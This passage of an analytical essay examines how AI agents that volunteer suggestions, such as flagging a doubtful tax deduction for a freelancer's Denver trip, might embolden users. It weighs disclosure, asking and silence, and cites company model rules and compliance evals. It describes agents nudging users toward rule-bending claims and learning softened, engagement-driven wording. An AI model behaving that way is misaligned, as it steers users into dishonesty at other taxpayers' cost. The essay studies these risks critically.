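The claim that accepting an agent's shortcut makes the user's next request bolder is an inference from other settings. The escalation experiments did not use AI agents, and the closest AI studies each lack part of that sequence. Karnam and colleagues did not score how bold the ChatGPT requests were, the players in Leib and colleagues' study reported only one roll each, and the programming students in Chen and colleagues' study had no rule to break.

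A direct test could run over several sessions with three groups. The first would use an agent that only did what they asked, the second would get the same questionable suggestion each time, and the third would get suggestions slightly bolder than their own last request. In the final session, the agents would make no suggestions, and raters who didn't know which group each user was in would score the requests users wrote.

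The comparison should include people who declined the suggestions. If the true effect were 0.15 standard deviations, as in the replication of Monin and Miller's study, researchers would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

That design measures the effect of receiving suggestions, not of accepting them. To get closer to the effect of accepting, researchers could randomly assign people to opt in or opt out. Suppose 40% of people accept Denver when they have to opt in and 70% when they have to opt out, and the share who make a bold request in the next session rises from 20% to 26%. If the default affects later requests only by changing who accepts, the 30 extra acceptances per 100 people led to six extra people making bold requests. Among people whose answer depended on the default, accepting would then have raised the chance of a bold request by 6/30, or 20 percentage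 points.

But the assumption behind that calculation is doubtful. An opt-out message may sound more like permission than an opt-in question does, and it could embolden even people who opt out.

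## How an agent can volunteer ideas without pushing

A good remedy has to keep the client mileage suggestion and still address the Denver case. Removing all suggestions is the surest way to keep them from making people bolder, but the freelancer who asked only for sorted receipts would then never hear about the mileage and would pay more tax than they owe. They probably wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know what they had missed.

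### The case for speaking up

Bui and Evangelopoulos argue that coding agents should spot problems and opportunities before the developer thinks to ask. They call each finding an "insight", meaning a timely hypothesis about what matters next, paired with a decision on whether to raise it.

An agent must volunteer an insight only when it is worth interrupting the developer at that moment and rests on evidence a reviewer could trace, such as a file or a log. The agent must also fit the form to the situation, by asking a question when it doesn't know what the developer wants and drafting a change only when the task is clear. The developer's reaction must be able to change what the agent does next time.

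The first check matters because people need time to recover from interruptions. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes when the work involved architecture or security. In another study they cite, an assistant learned from feedback how long to delay its code suggestions, and the share that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%.

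They propose three measures for scoring agents. Insight Decision Quality covers the choice to speak, Context Grounding Score covers the evidence behind it, and Learning Lift covers improvement after feedback. They have not yet reported results for any of the three. They also compared public descriptions of five coding agents already in use and found that none documented how the agent weighs the downside of interrupting or deliberately chooses silence.

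The Denver suggestion would pass all four checks. The freelancer is preparing a return, the calendar shows the trip, asking a question makes sense because facts are missing, and the agent can learn from the answer. But the checks don't cover downsides for anyone except the developer. The fourth check could even do harm if the agent learns to offer bolder ideas to users who accept them. It would be safer to let users' reactions change the timing and wording of suggestions, but not how far those suggestions bend a rule.

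### The companies' own rules

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, treats withholding information as a possible form of lying (OpenAI, 2025). By default, a model must not deliberately withhold anything that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It should also disclose possible side effects of its advice, especially ones the request didn't clearly imply. Developers and users can override this default only with explicit instructions.

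To protect users' autonomy, OpenAI forbids its models from steering people toward the model's own agenda, including through selective emphasis. A model should consider the user's long-term goals without acting on goals the user never set. For example, it may suggest ways to handle a difficult colleague but may not message the colleague.

Models also must not pursue revenue or upselling as goals. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that responses should benefit the user, not increase revenue or time on the site that does the user no good.

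OpenAI wants models to favour approaches that disrupt third parties as little as possible, and to refuse help with illicit behaviour. They must not encourage such behaviour either, so they can't propose the beach lie. But they must not act as enforcers of law or morality.

These rules don't clearly cover the Denver flights, because claiming them may be lawful. The closest guidance concerns legal, medical and financial matters, where a model should inform the user but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. An agent could explain that whether the flights qualify depends on the trip's main purpose, but it should not say that they do. This guidance helps with how to discuss the flights, but it doesn't settle whether to bring them up. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Their changes mainly concern teenagers, false premises and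 models' limits, not unrequested suggestions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar purpose. Anthropic uses it in training and wrote it to explain the reasons for the company's intentions, because it believes reasons are more likely to instil good values. Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that the document combines "hard constraints", which nobody may change, with behaviours that users and the companies building on Claude can adjust. A hard constraint is unlikely to cover a doubtful travel deduction, so Claude's handling of Denver would probably depend on its judgement and on the instructions of whoever runs the tax product.

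Published rules also describe only how a model is meant to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI has measured the gap for its own models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested these models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply from 1 to 7, including its own, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

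Guo and Wolfe warn against drawing strong conclusions from these totals, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The tests also use simple, everyday text conversations, so the results don't show how well an agent follows the rules while working through someone's files.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside audit of older models. It tested each company's models against that company's published rules, with one of the company's own models as the judge. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, though Anthropic's rules at that time were its 2023 constitution. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on regulated advice, the rule closest to the Denver question. The automated judges could be very literal, and marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule on emergencies called for generic advice.

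### Silence, asking and assisting

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) studies when an assistant should speak at all. In the first study, a researcher secretly played the AI while 14 people explored a public dashboard on fatal police use of force. The participants accepted 38 of the 70 unrequested offers of help. The other 32 often offered the right kind of help at the wrong moment, or came when the researcher should have asked first or said nothing. The team then built SpotMe, a browser assistant that chooses between staying silent, asking whether the user wants help, and helping directly.

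The modes fit the freelancer's three suggestions fairly well. The agent could assist with the mileage by adding it as a draft entry that the freelancer can delete. It could ask about Denver, because the answer depends on facts it doesn't have, and it could stay silent about the beach.

This only works if the agent can tell a doubtful idea from a false one. Asking can also influence the freelancer. "Shall I class Denver as business?" reveals the shortcut and lets the freelancer take it with one word. A broader question, such as "Do you want me to look for deductions beyond these receipts?", lets the freelancer decide before seeing a specific idea, but a yes authorises almost anything.

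People also stop reading questions that come too often. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A polite question can also resemble a teaser. When OpenAI cut back on teaser-style phrasing in March 2026, one of its examples was "If you want…", but an agent might also begin a good offer this way.

### Naming the cost to others

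When an agent suggests a shortcut, it could say in the same sentence what the shortcut saves and who it would hurt. This follows from OpenAI's rule about disclosing the side effects of advice. The best experimental support is Engelmann and colleagues' finding that people asked for less cheating when the dial was labeled "cheating" instead of "profit". But that label described the wrongdoing rather than a victim, so the finding doesn't show that naming a victim would work.

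Tax is a hard case for this design because even a lawful claim, such as the mileage deduction, reduces government revenue. An agent that wrote "this costs other taxpayers $250" would discourage the user from making that claim. The agent has to explain what is wrong with a claim, including but not limited to the loss to others. For the Denver trip, it could write: "Five of the seven days were personal. If the trip was mainly a holiday, claiming the flights would pass part of its cost to other taxpayers."

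An agent can more easily point out what a suggestion would cost someone else when only one person would pay. If it suggests that a freelancer bill a client for travel time the contract doesn't mention, it can add that the client hasn't agreed to pay for it. The freelancer knows that client and may want to work with them again. Millions of unknown taxpayers are much easier to ignore, so adding this kind of note may help more with invoices than with tax returns.

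An agent can also undermine the disclosure by making the cost sound trivial, as in "This technically shifts a few dollars to other taxpayers." Bandura describes this kind of minimizing as one way people morally disengage. A company that trains its agent on clicks could end up with such wording without intending to, if users accept more suggestions when the wording is softer.

### The proper route first

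The Model Spec includes an example of this design, in which a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, then offer information on appealing the insurer's decision or getting help from a patient advocate. The user's goal is legitimate, and these options may help them achieve it.

An agent that volunteers suggestions can offer the proper route before the user asks for an improper one. People favour the first option, so the order should help a little. The larger benefit may be that a lawful saving satisfies the user. For example, a freelancer who has just saved $250 in tax on the mileage may not care about an average of $48 from Denver.

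Making the lawful suggestion first could also backfire, because users who say yes to the mileage might then be more likely to say yes to the next suggestion (the foot-in-the-door effect). The agent can avoid that risk by stopping after the lawful suggestion. If it always follows a lawful idea with a doubtful one, users may come to see the first as an introduction to the second.

### Making the user put it in words

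The agent could take a doubtful shortcut only if the user explicitly asks for it, rather than offering a "yes" button. This would make it somewhat harder for the user to deny responsibility than a one-word reply would. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants were more honest when they had to write explicit rules than when they set a dial, though some rule-writers still asked for cheating.

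OpenAI forbids its models to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, so the agent may not ask "Are you trying to cheat?" It should be able to ask about the facts that determine the tax treatment, because it needs them to do the job properly.

An agent's question can also coach the user. If the agent tells a freelancer "I can include the flights if you confirm that the trip was mainly for business", the freelancer learns what to claim. An open question reveals less about the rule, though a freelancer who already knows it can still lie.

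### Rewriting the Denver suggestion

An agent could combine the last two designs in one message after it has sorted the receipts:

"I've added 1,200 miles of client driving, which the receipts didn't show. For Denver, I can add the costs directly related to your two client meetings. I've left out the flights because whether they count depends on the trip's main purpose, and five of the seven days look personal. If that's wrong, what was the trip mainly for?"

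The message starts with two lawful deductions and leaves out the doubtful one by default. It also gives the freelancer a chance to correct the agent, since the calendar might not show, for example, that the friends were also potential clients. If the freelancer explains this, the agent can keep the answer with the return, where it may help if the IRS asks.

In the earlier calculation, a freelancer who already had the idea but had to find the words still came out $8 ahead, so the extra typing alone wouldn't deter the claim. The design changes the outcome only if explaining the trip adds more than $8 of discomfort, as it might for someone who has to write "it was mainly a business trip" and knows that it wasn't. Someone who believes the trip was for business wouldn't feel that discomfort and would still make the claim. The design should therefore deter dishonest claims more than sincere ones,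 though these dollar figures are invented and the real effect could be much smaller.

### Letting users turn suggestions off

Users differ in how much initiative they want from an assistant. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that repeated bad experiences can lead people to ignore suggestions or disable them. A few doubtful suggestions could therefore cause a user to miss the good ones too.

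A single off switch has the same drawback, because it removes the mileage along with Denver. SpotMe offers finer control by letting users separately set what it may observe, how far it may participate and which kinds of help it may give. In a study with 16 people, Khan and colleagues found that participants could leave all its sources of information on while limiting it to asking or staying silent. A freelancer could similarly let an agent read the calendar without letting it volunteer anything. The sessions were staged, so they don't show which settings people would keep for months.

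Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated users and then let it adapt to real ones. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. The assistant learned preferences about timing, priorities, autonomy, style and context, but not about how loosely it may interpret a rule. A tax agent could add a setting for that, such as "suggest only deductions that are clearly allowed".

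If an agent had a setting to limit bold suggestions, the default would matter a great deal, since many people never open the settings. People who want bold ideas would turn the limit off, so it would mostly protect those who are already cautious or who keep the default. Companies could get credit for a setting that does very little. Khan and colleagues cite research in which controls that had no effect on a system still made people feel more in control.

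SpotMe can also show users some of the suggestions it withheld, with its reasons. Participants found that this made its silence easier to understand and dispute. But if a tax agent showed "withheld: class the Denver flights as business", it would be making the suggestion it had decided not to make.

### When warnings fail or advertise

People may ignore the wording in any design that relies on it. In the die-roll experiments, advice to be honest did not reduce lying, and telling players that an AI had written the dishonest advice did not weaken its effect. Warnings can also sound preachy. Ahmed and colleagues found that many refusals from older Claude models were long and included comments that could seem judgemental. GPT-4.1 did better by OpenAI's standard, under which refusals should be brief and not preachy.

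A warning is more likely to work if it gives people new information, as the conservative advice about lunches probably did in Swider's experiment. An agent can state that five of the seven days were personal without commenting on integrity. Similarly, OpenAI says that when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should mention the heavy regulation but not open with a list of ethical questions.

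The objection that a warning also advertises the shortcut is harder to answer. Suppose that 10 of 100 freelancers already plan to claim the Denver flights and the other 90 haven't thought of it. If a warning stops four of the ten but leads 5% of the others to claim, it causes 4.5 doubtful claims while preventing only 4.

In general, a warning to everyone reduces doubtful claims only if

p × d > (1 − p) × a

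Here p is the share of users who already plan to take the shortcut, d is the share of those users whom the warning deters, and a is the share of all other users who adopt the idea because of the warning. If d is 40% and a is 5%, p must exceed about 11% for the warning to deter more users than it prompts.

An agent can improve these odds by waiting until the user raises the subject. If the freelancer asks about the Denver flights, p is already high and the warning reveals little. The agent doesn't need to warn against the beach lie until someone proposes it. The rewritten Denver message is a compromise, because it mentions the flights to explain why they are missing. An agent that expects few users to think of deducting the flights could mention only the meeting costs, but honest users with a good case for deducting them might then miss a lawful deduction.

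### When users prefer fewer scruples

A company that adopts these designs may lose customers to one that doesn't. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments preferred dishonest agents when cheating paid. But the most popular adviser in the Australian tax survey was honest and risk-averse, which suggests that many people will choose a restrained adviser when a bad claim could get them into trouble.

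Ao and Wu describe a less obvious way demand could shrink. In their model, two people meet at random and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. In their example, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person earns 0 and the other earns 5.

Some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. With these payoffs, conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate if they think there is at least a 50% chance that the other side will. Nobody can see which type the other person is, so if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates and everybody earns 1.

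Each person can use one of two AI agents, and each sees which one the other has picked. The "moral" agent can only cooperate, while the unconstrained one leaves the choice open. Choosing the moral agent makes a promise to cooperate believable, so other conditional cooperators cooperate too, but selfish people can also see the promise and take advantage of it.

If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population and is below one half, the share of them who choose the moral agent is

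1 − (1 − x) / 5x

or zero if that is negative. The table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to four values of x. The payoffs leave out the extra satisfaction.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral agent | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

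At 40%, both groups earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral agent, but selfish people gain more. The model assumes that the more profitable type becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls, and demand for the moral agent falls too. Once that share reaches one in six, nobody uses the agent and cooperation stops. The population then has fewer conditional cooperators than it started with.

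Ao and Wu also vary the assumptions. If each side can see the other's agent only half the time, the moral agent loses its last users when conditional cooperators fall to one in three, so the erosion stops sooner. If the agent's restraint fails 10% of the time, it stays attractive slightly longer and the erosion continues to about 15.5%. If people may refuse to deal with each other, one possible outcome is that everyone uses the moral agent and turns away anyone who doesn't. Both types then earn 3 and the erosion stops, but outcomes that favour selfish people are also possible.

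This theoretical result describes how types of people spread through a population, and nobody in the model becomes less scrupulous by using an agent. It also fits the freelancer's fee negotiations better than their tax return. When two agents negotiate a fee, a client who sees that the freelancer's agent cannot bluff may deal more openly, or may exploit that. On a tax return, nobody cooperates more because the agent is moral, so its users give up the doubtful savings and get little in return beyond a lower risk of penalties. A tax agency could change that by auditing returns less often when they come from agents whose limits it has verified, which would give even selfish users a reason to choose a moral agent.
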